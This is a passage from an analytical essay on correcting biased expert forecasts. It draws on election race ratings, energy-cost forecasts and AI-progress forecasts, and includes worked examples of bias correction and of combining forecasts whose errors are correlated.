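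The final ratings also underestimated Democrats. In *Notes on the State of a Wipeout*, Kondik admits that he and his colleagues at Sabato's Crystal Ball thought they had predicted large Democratic gains, but should have predicted larger ones. *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) counts more than a dozen House seats that Democrats won even though none of ten forecasts favored them there. Because the polls missed in the same direction, this one year is weak evidence on whether raters are still slow at the end of a campaign. It is not enough reason for FiftyPlusOne to keep some of its shift through Election Day.

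### Spotting a lag before the result

A rater's revisions can show that their forecasts lag the evidence, even before the outcome is known. A rater who expects on Monday to move a seat toward the Democrats on Friday should move it on Monday. An up-to-date rater's revisions should therefore be hard to predict, and a long run of them in one direction suggests that the rater is moving too cautiously. Stanton (2026) reported in *Map Shows Closest House Races as Cook Shifts 19 Seats Toward Democrats* that in late October 2026 Cook moved 19 House seats toward Democrats and none toward Republicans in one update. A week later, according to Edwards, Cook changed 14 more House and Senate ratings, again mostly in the Democrats' favor.

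One piece of national news can move every seat at once, so a forecaster needs revisions from many campaigns to tell slowness from news.

The revision test is more useful in AI than in elections because it works on forecasts whose outcomes are decades away. For example, the AI researchers' median date moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the two, so news can explain that move. If the median keeps getting earlier with each survey, a better explanation is that the researchers are updating too slowly.

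### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is one of the few large tests of AI forecasts over about three years. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, who were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes.

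Four of those 38 measured AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
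| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events with a 9 percent chance sometimes happen, so no single row proves a bias. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But they weren't independent, because better language models helped with all of them. However closely the outcomes were linked, the chance of all four can't exceed the smallest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the specialists. The evidence of a downward bias is therefore strong for the superforecasters but only moderate for the specialists.

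In the same tournament, both groups expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tons, which was five doublings too high, and the specialists 0.60 million, which was almost six. Adjusting these forecasts on the assumption that experts underestimate new technology would have made them worse.

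In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur, and extending the trend works well on such questions. The algorithm's good record here therefore comes mostly from questions that have little in common with AI benchmarks.

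An earlier experiment suggests that some forecasters learn from their errors. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on benchmarks, including MATH. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters at first gave forecasts that were far too low. By the second year the experts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated the scores. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus.

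### Fast-progress believers in 2025

The forecasts in the 2025 AI Digest survey seem unlikely to need an upward correction. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. According to Epoch AI, most of those with experience in AI had five years or less.

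On the four benchmarks scored in percent, their median forecasts missed by −1 point (FrontierMath), −20 (Cybench), −13 (OSWorld) and +7 (SWE-bench Verified). The average is −6.6 with a standard error of about 6, so these results are compatible with no bias at all. (Even that treats four benchmarks from the same year as independent.)

Outside the benchmarks, they made large errors in both directions. Their revenue forecast was almost one doubling too low. They also predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did, so that forecast was 1.7 doublings too high. An upward correction would have made the first forecast more accurate and the second less accurate.

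The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the CBRN question. Many respondents doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help in making a CBRN weapon.

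People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but they were no more accurate, so relying only on their forecasts wouldn't have corrected these biases.

### A panel that was still too low

The bias persisted at the end of 2025, at least on one hard coding test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round of the institute's expert panel held from November 20 to December 20. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

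The set had only 15 problems, so what looks like five years of progress in a few weeks may partly be luck. A reader commented that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them and that four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. A model that solves 14 percent of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5 percent of the time. Such luck is unlikely, but less so when several companies keep submitting models and only the best result counts. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but by much less than the headline numbers suggest.

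### Energy costs

Energy researchers have compared expert judgment with trend models on the same quantities, a comparison that would also be useful for AI forecasting. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks forecasts made in earlier years for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from structured interviews and surveys. The models used either Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, or Wright's law, under which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

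The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods predicted costs that were too high for five of the six. If a model is 20 percent too high and the experts are 40 percent too high, an equal blend is 30 percent too high, and no weights between zero and one can bring it below 20.

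Meng and colleagues suspect that government policies and market changes across the whole energy sector drove costs down faster than either past data or expert forecasts implied. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the climate research center CMCC, they warn against concluding that models usually beat experts, because the study covered only six technologies, whose costs tend to move together, and at most ten years. Some of the experts' forecast ranges included the actual value.

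The experts' ranges were also too narrow, which shifting the center of a forecast doesn't fix. Suppose a panel's 90 percent intervals contain the outcome only half the time, with no bias in either direction. Under a bell curve, a 90 percent interval reaches 1.64 standard deviations each way and a 50 percent interval reaches 0.67, so the true standard deviation is 1.64/0.67, or about 2.4, times what the panel implied. Making the intervals 2.4 times as wide around the same center corrects this.

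One reason experts forecast cautiously is fear of ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in cost over ten years, even though solar power had already done it. AI experts may feel the same pressure when a trend implies that machines will do months of work unaided. An anonymous survey should reduce this pressure, though panelists who have spent years trying to sound reasonable in public may answer just as cautiously in private.

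### Trends have biases too

Correcting expert forecasts by moving them toward a trend assumes that the trend is right. Trends in AI have at least four biases, which don't all skew forecasts in the same direction.

A benchmark has a ceiling, often below 100 percent because some questions are faulty. Suppose the best score rises from 60 to 80 percent in a year and the ceiling is 92 percent. A straight line predicts 100 percent next year, which is above the ceiling. A forecaster can instead extend the growth in the ratio of the score to the remaining room, s/(92 − s), where s is the score. This ratio rose from 60/32 = 1.9 to 80/12 = 6.7, a factor of 3.6. Another year of growth at that rate gives a ratio of 23.7, which corresponds to a score of 88 percent.

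People often forget that benchmarks have ceilings. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the benchmark's estimated maximum. Forecasts can still be too high when people allow for the ceiling. Many respondents reasoned that SWE-bench Verified would level off near 90 percent, but the median forecast of 88 percent was still 7 points too high. Epoch AI thinks faulty questions were probably not the cause of the shortfall. Together, models had solved 87 percent of the problems at least once, though no single model scored above 81 percent.

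The second bias comes from what companies and testers choose to report. Companies train hard for the benchmarks they put in their announcements, so scores on those can rise faster than general ability. Scores on other benchmarks look too low because nobody has run the newest models. The 2025 RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher. Correcting for selective reporting can also backfire, as it did with the Cybench forecasts.

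Record scores also include luck. If ten systems are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points above their true level on average. A trend drawn through record scores therefore starts too high, especially on small tests such as the 15-problem coding set. The error affects growth rates less when the number of systems and the size of the test stay about the same.

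Finally, the forecaster chooses where the trend starts. That choice alone can more than double METR's estimated growth rate, and a forecaster who prefers one answer can find a plausible reason to start in the year that produces it. A trend fitted to a long record can also lag behind recent changes, much as race raters do. Suppose a time horizon doubles 1.5 times a year for four years and then 3 times a year for two. A straight line fitted to all seven yearly measurements has a slope of 1.9 doublings a year. At the last measurement, the line is already 1.1 doublings too low. If the fast rate continues for another year, the line will be 2.1 doublings too low, a factor of more than 4.

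Starting from the latest measurement instead of the fitted line avoids half of that error, leaving a miss of 1.1 doublings. The other half comes from the slope, and fitting the trend to a shorter record would fix it only if the fast rate lasts. A forecaster can at least choose the length of the record by a fixed rule, such as using whichever length best predicted the following year in the past, and write the rule down before seeing the resulting forecast.

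### Should AI experts get an upward correction?

There is a decent case for correcting forecasts of benchmark scores upward. Those made in 2021, 2022 and late 2025 were mostly too low, and there are plausible reasons for the bias. Election race ratings are a precedent. A crude correction for their lag improved them in 2026, even though it was much too small.

Whether to apply a correction depends on how well a forecaster knows the bias. Call the true bias b. The forecaster estimates it by averaging past errors from n separate periods, and the errors vary around b with a standard deviation σ. Subtracting the estimate removes b² from the mean squared error but adds σ²/n, because the estimate is itself uncertain. The correction helps only if b is larger than σ/√n. The best fraction of the estimated bias to subtract is

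n / (n + σ²/b²).

With b = 1 doubling, σ = 1 doubling and two periods of data, that is two-thirds. FiftyPlusOne's rule for pollsters has the same form. For a pollster's lean in one race, it keeps only n/(n + 20) of any extra difference after n polls, since most of a lean belongs to the firm and not to the race. It also caps the weight of a firm's lean in past elections at about a fifth of the estimate for House polls and a tenth for Senate polls. Those caps are a warning to AI forecasters, who want to correct next year's panel almost entirely from past years' data.

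The bias may also change size because experts can read about their own mistakes. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that in 2020, wind energy specialists expected costs in 2050 to be half of what a similar survey had predicted in 2015. They had changed their minds after watching costs fall for five years. Halving the 2020 forecasts to correct for the error in the 2015 survey would therefore have made the same correction twice. Individual AI forecasters adjust too. Ajeya Cotra had already put her median for the end of 2026 above the long-run trend, and a standard upward shift would have raised it again.

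But experts sometimes learn slowly or not at all. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent research that found many cost projections for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic after decades of falling prices. The Forecasting Research Institute published its findings that AI progress had been underestimated in September 2025, two months before its panel gave the 14 percent forecast.

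Election raters have overcorrected as well. When the evidence about the 2022 midterms conflicted, the Crystal Ball's editors at the University of Virginia's Center for Politics relied on history. They expected Joe Biden's low approval rating and the usual midterm losses to push some of the key races toward Republicans, and later called this a misread. FiftyPlusOne's correction is safer because it moves ratings toward the current national polls, which were close in 2022, so the size of the shift depends on the year. However, any error in those polls carries over into the corrected ratings.

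### A worked example

Suppose that a panel has forecast the time horizon at the end of each of the last three years. Its medians were too low by 1.4, 1.0 and then 0.6 doublings. For the coming year it says 32 hours. (All these numbers are invented.)

A fixed correction adds the average error, 1.0 doubling, and gives 64 hours. A more careful forecaster would notice that the errors are shrinking. Counting each older year half as much as the one after it gives

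(4 × 0.6 + 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.4) / 7 = 0.83 doublings.

If the forecaster thinks the variance of the errors is about three times the squared bias, the fraction to keep under the formula above is 3/(3 + 3), or half. That leaves 0.41 doublings, and the corrected forecast is 43 hours.

The table compares squared errors, in doublings, for two possible outcomes. The answer is 32 hours if the experts have fully learned and 64 hours if the old average bias has returned.

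| Correction | Forecast | Outcome 32 hours | Outcome 64 hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 hours | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Partial | 43 hours | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Fixed | 64 hours | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The partial correction never has the smallest error in any column, but its average error is about half that of the other two options when the old bias is equally likely to return or not. The fixed correction is better than no correction only if the forecaster thinks the bias is more likely than not to return. If that probability is 80 percent, the best correction is 0.8 doublings, or about 56 hours.

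Forecasters should correct the panel's bias before setting the weights, because otherwise the panel gets too little weight for an error they could have mostly removed. Suppose the panel's errors have a bias of 1 doubling and a standard deviation of 0.7, while the trend has no bias and a standard deviation of 1. If the forecaster weights each by the inverse of its mean squared error, the panel's precision is 1/(1 + 0.49) = 0.67 and the trend's is 1, so the panel gets 40 percent of the weight. If the forecaster knew the bias exactly and subtracted it, the panel would get 67 percent. If the forecaster estimated the bias from three years of data, the panel's variance after correction would be 0.49 × (1 + 1/3) = 0.65, and it would get 60 percent.

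That calculation assumes the bias is stable. If experts are learning at an unknown speed, the forecast should include that uncertainty too. In the example above, being unsure whether the bias is 0 or 1 adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, which raises the panel's standard deviation from 0.7 to about 0.86.

### Asking a different question

Avoiding a biased question is sometimes easier than correcting the answers. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) recommends against asking experts to predict costs directly, which they have done badly, especially for young technologies. It describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024, in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customizing. The researchers then look up how fast costs fell for earlier technologies with similar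 ratings. When they checked the method against actual costs for onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected and actual ranges overlapped by 83 to 100 percent.

The AI version would ask panelists about things they know firsthand, such as whether a chip shortage will delay the next generation of models, or which kinds of work current models still can't do. A statistical model fitted to past progress would then convert their answers into a time horizon or a score. Nobody has tested this in AI. One weakness is that AI forecasters have only a few generations of language models to compare, whereas energy researchers could look up dozens of earlier technologies.

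## Shared information and three ways to use judgment

Most AI experts have seen the trend charts, so a forecaster who averages their answers with the trend can count the same evidence twice. Suppose METR's chart implies a time horizon of 64 hours at the end of next year, while everything else an expert knows suggests 16. She takes the midpoint, counted in doublings, and answers 32. A forecaster then averages her answer with the trend in the same way and publishes about 45 hours. The published forecast unintentionally gives the chart three-quarters of the weight.

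If the chart and her other knowledge are independent and equally reliable, the best forecast is her own 32 hours, and the trend should get no extra weight. Another expert might start from the same chart and lower its forecast to 32 hours on a whim, and that answer should get no weight. Because the two experts give the same number, the forecaster needs to know how large each source's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated to tell them apart.

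### Weights for correlated errors

The earlier polling example used a formula for correlated errors that J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published in 1969. With σₜ and σₑ as the standard deviations of the trend's and the experts' errors, and ρ as their correlation, the experts' weight is

wₑ = (σₜ² − ρσₜσₑ) / (σₜ² + σₑ² − 2ρσₜσₑ)

and the trend gets the rest. With ρ = 0 this is ordinary precision weighting. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) restates the assumptions: both forecasts are unbiased, the weights sum to one, and the forecaster wants the smallest average squared error. Someone who would rather be too early about AI than too late needs different weights, since lopsided costs can change the best weights a lot, according to *Forecast combinations*.

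Suppose the trend's errors have a standard deviation of 1 doubling and the experts' errors 2. The formula becomes (1 − 2ρ)/(5 − 4ρ).

| Correlation | Expert weight | Trend weight | Standard deviation of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the experts' forecast is like a copy of the trend with unrelated errors, so it adds nothing useful and gets no weight. In general, the less accurate source gets no weight when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 1/2.

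A negative weight on the experts moves the blend away from their forecast. At a correlation of 0.8, when the trend is 1 doubling too low, the experts are 1.6 doublings too low on average. An expert forecast below the trend therefore suggests that the trend is too low. If the trend gives 64 hours (6 doublings) and the experts give 16 (4 doublings), the best forecast is 1.33 × 6 − 0.33 × 4 = 6.67 doublings, or about 100 hours, which is higher than either forecast.

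In theory, that blend is as accurate as one made from independent sources. Few forecasters would publish it, and I think they would be right not to.

Giving the experts a weight of −0.33 instead of ignoring them offers a small gain at a large risk. It cuts the standard deviation from 1.00 to 0.89 if the correlation really is 0.8, but raises it to 1.49 if the errors turn out to be independent.

As with the election weights, ten or so past errors are too few to measure the correlation precisely enough to rule that out. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warned that such estimates are unstable without a lot of data, especially when the forecasts are highly correlated, as economic forecasts often are. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, found that negative weights appear when the combined sources are highly correlated and have similar variances. They consider the usual practice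 of setting negative weights to zero sensible but not optimal.

When two sources are highly correlated and have similar variances, a small difference in accuracy can change their weights greatly. *Combination of Forecasts* notes that equally accurate sources get equal weights. But if the correlation is 0.98 and one source's standard deviation is 5 percent larger than the other's, its weight falls from 50 percent to −65 percent. No AI forecaster can distinguish a 5 percent difference from luck.

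Correlation also affects how sure the forecaster should be. If two sources each have an error standard deviation of 1, their equal-weight average has a standard deviation of 0.71 when the errors are independent, but 0.95 when their correlation is 0.8. A forecaster who keeps equal weights should at least widen the forecast range to account for the correlation.

Recent AI forecasts seem to share errors. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had also expected slower progress, with figures for the end of 2026 that came from continuing the trend. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only a little too optimistic. The errors could be correlated, or forecasters could have a steady downward bias, which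 would call for a correction instead of new weights. One period of fast progress isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A less accurate source can improve a forecast more than a more accurate one if its errors are independent of the trend's. In the example, experts with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the trend's errors add nothing to the trend. A group with a standard deviation of 3 but independent errors would get 10 percent of the weight and cut the blend's standard deviation to 0.95. This is a reason to consult people who know about chip factories or customer budgets, even if they are mediocre forecasters of AI.

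### Why FiftyPlusOne leaves out prediction markets

Election modelers face the same problem with betting prices. FiftyPlusOne excludes them because traders read forecasting models, so a model that used the prices would partly be using its own output. FiftyPlusOne calls this a "poisonous logical circularity" and argues that any forecaster who uses market prices should also show readers a version without them.

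Suppose a model puts 80 percent of its weight on polls and 20 percent on a market price, while traders put half their weight on the model and half on their own information. The polls imply a 60 percent chance of winning, and the traders' information implies 80 percent. Once the model and the market stop reacting to each other, the model gives 62 percent and the market 71 percent. They differ by 9 points, although the evidence behind them differs by 20. The traders' own information has only 11 percent of the weight in the model, even though the modeler gave the market price 20 percent.

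*How good are election prediction markets?* (2022) raises a related concern that bettors may just follow the news, which would make the odds a noisy summary of it. Strength In Numbers' *Why we trust real polls over prediction markets* adds that Polymarket's users are disproportionately young, male and Republican-leaning, and that bogus trades distort prices. These concerns are about accuracy, and the circularity would remain even if the traders were representative and honest.

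The same objection applies to race ratings, which FiftyPlusOne does use. It acknowledges that the raters consult much of the same data and may react to forecasting models. The raters' private information is a good reason to include their ratings, but the basic weights don't adjust for the overlap. The election-eve House weights suggest that the ratings' errors have 2.2 times the standard deviation of the polls' errors. If so, a blend of only those two sources should give the ratings no weight once the correlation between their errors passes 0.45. The ratings get about 10 percent of the weight, so they can't do much harm whatever the correlation is.

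AI forecasters also borrow from one another. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that models when AI will automate AI research, estimated how fast AI's speedup of coding was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. He chose 5 months, partly deferring to his co-author Eli Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Deferring to them may well have been wise, but anyone who averages Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

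### Averaging finished forecasts

The simplest way to use judgment is to collect complete forecasts from experts and average them. This needs no model of how the experts think, and anyone can score the forecasts separately later. But the person combining them can't see what evidence went into each forecast.

Grouping similar sources helps keep one type from dominating a combined forecast. PollyVote, a long-running project that combines election forecasts, averages within each type of source and then across six types. *The PollyVote forecast for the 2016 American presidential election* (2016) explains that a simple average of all the forecasts would overrepresent regression models, because there are several, and give prediction markets very little weight. With nine AI forecasts based on METR's chart and one expert panel, a simple average gives the chart at least 90 percent of the weight. Averaging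 the nine first and then averaging the result with the panel gives each group half.

The grouping removes duplicates within a type but not between types. If the panelists based their answers on METR's chart, the chart still gets more than half the weight. A survey could reduce this overlap by asking each expert for a forecast before showing the trend and again afterward. The difference between the two forecasts would show how much the chart influences experts who didn't already know it, though an AI panel may include few of them.

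### Asking experts for a model's inputs

A forecaster can instead ask experts about the parts of the problem they understand and let a model combine the answers. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tried this using forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament, in which participants had badly underestimated AI's benchmark scores.

The model was Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in May 2023. It uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute *transformative AI* would require, and projections of spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when that much will be available. Transformative AI here means AI accompanied by a rise in annual world output to more than 15 percent above its previous peak. Hadshar replaced Epoch's default values for spending and algorithmic progress with the tournament's forecasts and left most other inputs unchanged.

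| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, in powers of ten a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
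| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth made the biggest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The cost of the largest training run grows from $60 million to $1.1 billion in ten years at the bottom of Epoch's range, but only from $35 million to about $100 million at the top of the superforecasters' range. The superforecasters' $35 million was a forecast for 2024, yet Epoch estimated that the largest run had already cost $60 million in 2023. One team in the tournament reasoned that costs had been stuck around $10 million for several years.

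Factors other than optimism explain some of the gap between Epoch's forecasts and the tournament's. Epoch could use research published after the tournament closed in October 2022. Its ranges are also 80 percent intervals, while the tournament's run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th. Hadshar's post also gives Epoch's range for algorithmic progress as 0.21 to 0.65 in two tables but 0.35 to 0.75 in another.

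The tournament question on algorithms was a poor match for the model. Participants had to forecast how much less compute a program would need than AlexNet, a 2012 system, to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Some gave low forecasts because hardly anyone was submitting new results to the public record that the question relied on. That is a sensible way to predict the record, but such forecasts are little evidence of how fast language models are progressing.

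One team noted that efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, or 0.23 powers of ten a year. That rate is at the top of the experts' range and close to the bottom of Epoch's, so even a participant who fully trusted this trend would have ended up with a low input. Much of the disagreement about algorithms therefore came from which trend people extended, and little from whether they believed in trends.

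The same forecasters also estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2070 directly, and their estimates were far lower than the model's. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives 53 percent, but their direct estimate was 3.75 percent. With the experts' inputs, it gives 65 percent, but their direct estimate was 16 percent.

Forecasters who accepted both their own inputs and the model couldn't also hold the lower figures. Suppose a superforecaster thinks the model is right with probability m, and gives transformative AI by 2070 a 53 percent chance if it is. The total is then at least 0.53 × m, so a total of 3.75 percent means m is at most 7 percent. For the experts, the limit is 25 percent. Group medians don't have to obey this arithmetic exactly, but that can't explain so large a gap. Most of these people apparently doubted that enough compute would produce 15 percent growth.

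Asking experts only for inputs keeps the evidence separate, but it relies on an unstated assumption that the modeler has combined those inputs correctly. The modeler can easily address this by also asking each expert for an overall forecast and the probability that the model is roughly right. When the overall forecast differs from the model's result as much as it did here, the discussion should focus on the model's structure, because more questions about training costs won't resolve the disagreement.

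### Adjusting the result

Forecasters can also run a model and then adjust its answer. Ajeya Cotra did this in January 2026. The long-run trend gave just under 20 hours for the end of the year, and she raised that to 24.

By March 5 she considered that much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't rely on the exact figure. But METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

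Another of Cotra's reasons, that long projects usually divide into shorter pieces, does not appear in any chart. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split among several people, but a month of programming is easier, and a year of it nearly always consists of smaller jobs. An AI system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up, although she doubted this would fully work.

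The January adjustment from 20 hours to 24 was only about a quarter of a doubling, while going from 24 to 100 is about two doublings. The table compares her forecasts with the trend restarted from 12 hours and run for ten months, using each of METR's three doubling times.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Long-run trend in January | Just under 20 hours |
| Cotra in January | 24 hours |
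| Restarted, doubling every 196 days (data from 2019) | 35 hours |
| Restarted, doubling every 131 days (data from 2023) | 60 hours |
| Restarted, doubling every 89 days (data from 2024) | 128 hours |
| Cotra in March | Over 100 hours |

The level reported in November was about one work week. If that means 40 hours, her January median was 0.7 doublings too low and her March guess at least 1.3 too high. The 40-hour figure is too uncertain to tell which forecast was better. Still, restarting the slowest trend from the new measurement came closest, and the only judgment it required was the decision to restart.

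Research on business forecasting gives mixed support to adjustments like these. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners could adjust computer predictions of demand. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes helped most, while small ones often made the forecasts worse, and upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones. A plausible explanation is that planners made large changes only when they had a real reason, such as a promotion missing from the computer's data, but made small ones out of habit. Upward changes probably did worse because people with products to sell are optimistic, so this finding is weak evidence against raising AI forecasts, which have recently been too low.

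Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch (1990) tested a simpler rule, which gives equal weight to the model's forecast and the manager's, in five business forecasting situations. In all five, the combination beat either forecast alone. But the rule makes sense only if the manager's forecast isn't already an adjustment of the model's. Averaging Cotra's 24 hours with the trend's 20 would give about 22, which halves an adjustment that was already too small.

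### Model results and overall views

The AI Futures Project publishes its model's results separately from what each author believes after considering everything else. This lets readers see how much of a forecast is judgment and, eventually, whether the judgment made it more accurate.

The model itself also depends on judgment. Its August 2026 update includes a simple version that takes the speedup AI gives to programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speedup of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. The 3.5-month doubling time from the Anthropic surveys moves it to November 2027. Keeping the 5-month doubling time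 but starting from a speedup of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, moves it to spring 2030.

The full model combines three methods, based on coding speedup, company revenue and METR's time horizons, in a weighted mixture. The authors then adjust the result:

- Kokotajlo changed little. His median for Automated Coder was November 2027.
- Lifland moved his later, to January 2030, because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress.
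- Brendan Halstead thought that 70 percent by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by 2035 were too confident, and cut them to 60 and 80. That is roughly what he would get by giving a one-in-eight chance to the possibility that the model is wrong and the milestone comes after 2035.

A forecaster who uses judgment twice can count the same doubt twice. A cautious forecaster may choose parameters that imply slow progress because something could go wrong, and then move the resulting forecast later for the same reason. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland had seen the simple version's results before choosing his.

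Kokotajlo also became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all three. If he tends to expect fast progress, all three dates will be early. Agreement would mean more if different people had set up each method independently.

### The November 2026 update

Three months later the project changed its forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent.

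All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. With such a system, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent.

The episode raises doubts about Lifland's earlier adjustments. A previous model had given December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but he had moved his own median to 2030, and in August he wrote that he was glad he had. If AI can replace researchers in 2027, it can presumably replace programmers by then too. In that case, the model's date was already too late, and his adjustment added to the error. None of these forecasts has resolved yet, so his 2030 median could still turn out to be right.

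This time the authors used the new evidence to filter the model's simulations. They kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the forecast later. Filtering is more disciplined than moving a date by hand, because the new fact enters once and the model calculates the consequences. But with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 of every 10,000 simulations would reach a speedup that large. The forecast then rests on futures that were unlikely under the model, and the authors were still unsure why the model had been wrong.

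They also ran several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these use Anthropic's data or its employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. If the errors of five such methods have an average correlation of 0.6, the five together provide about as much information as one and a half independent methods.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are updating too quickly. Anthropic may have had more compute for experiments, which would speed up research without AI doing more of it. He also objects to the step from automating AI research to matching top experts at almost everything, which the project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of happening before 2028. Progress in other fields may depend on data that someone has to collect there, and METR's report doesn't cover that. The second objection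 is stronger because the report is direct evidence only about research at one AI company. It should therefore move the forecast for automated researchers much more than the forecast for AI that can do every expert's job.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who in the 1950s compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. In his example, an equation gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the movies on Friday night. Someone who knows the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the equation, because the injury is certain, nearly decides the question, and is too rare for the equation to include. Meehl and his later co-authors worried that experts who are allowed to overrule a formula far too often think they have found such an exception.

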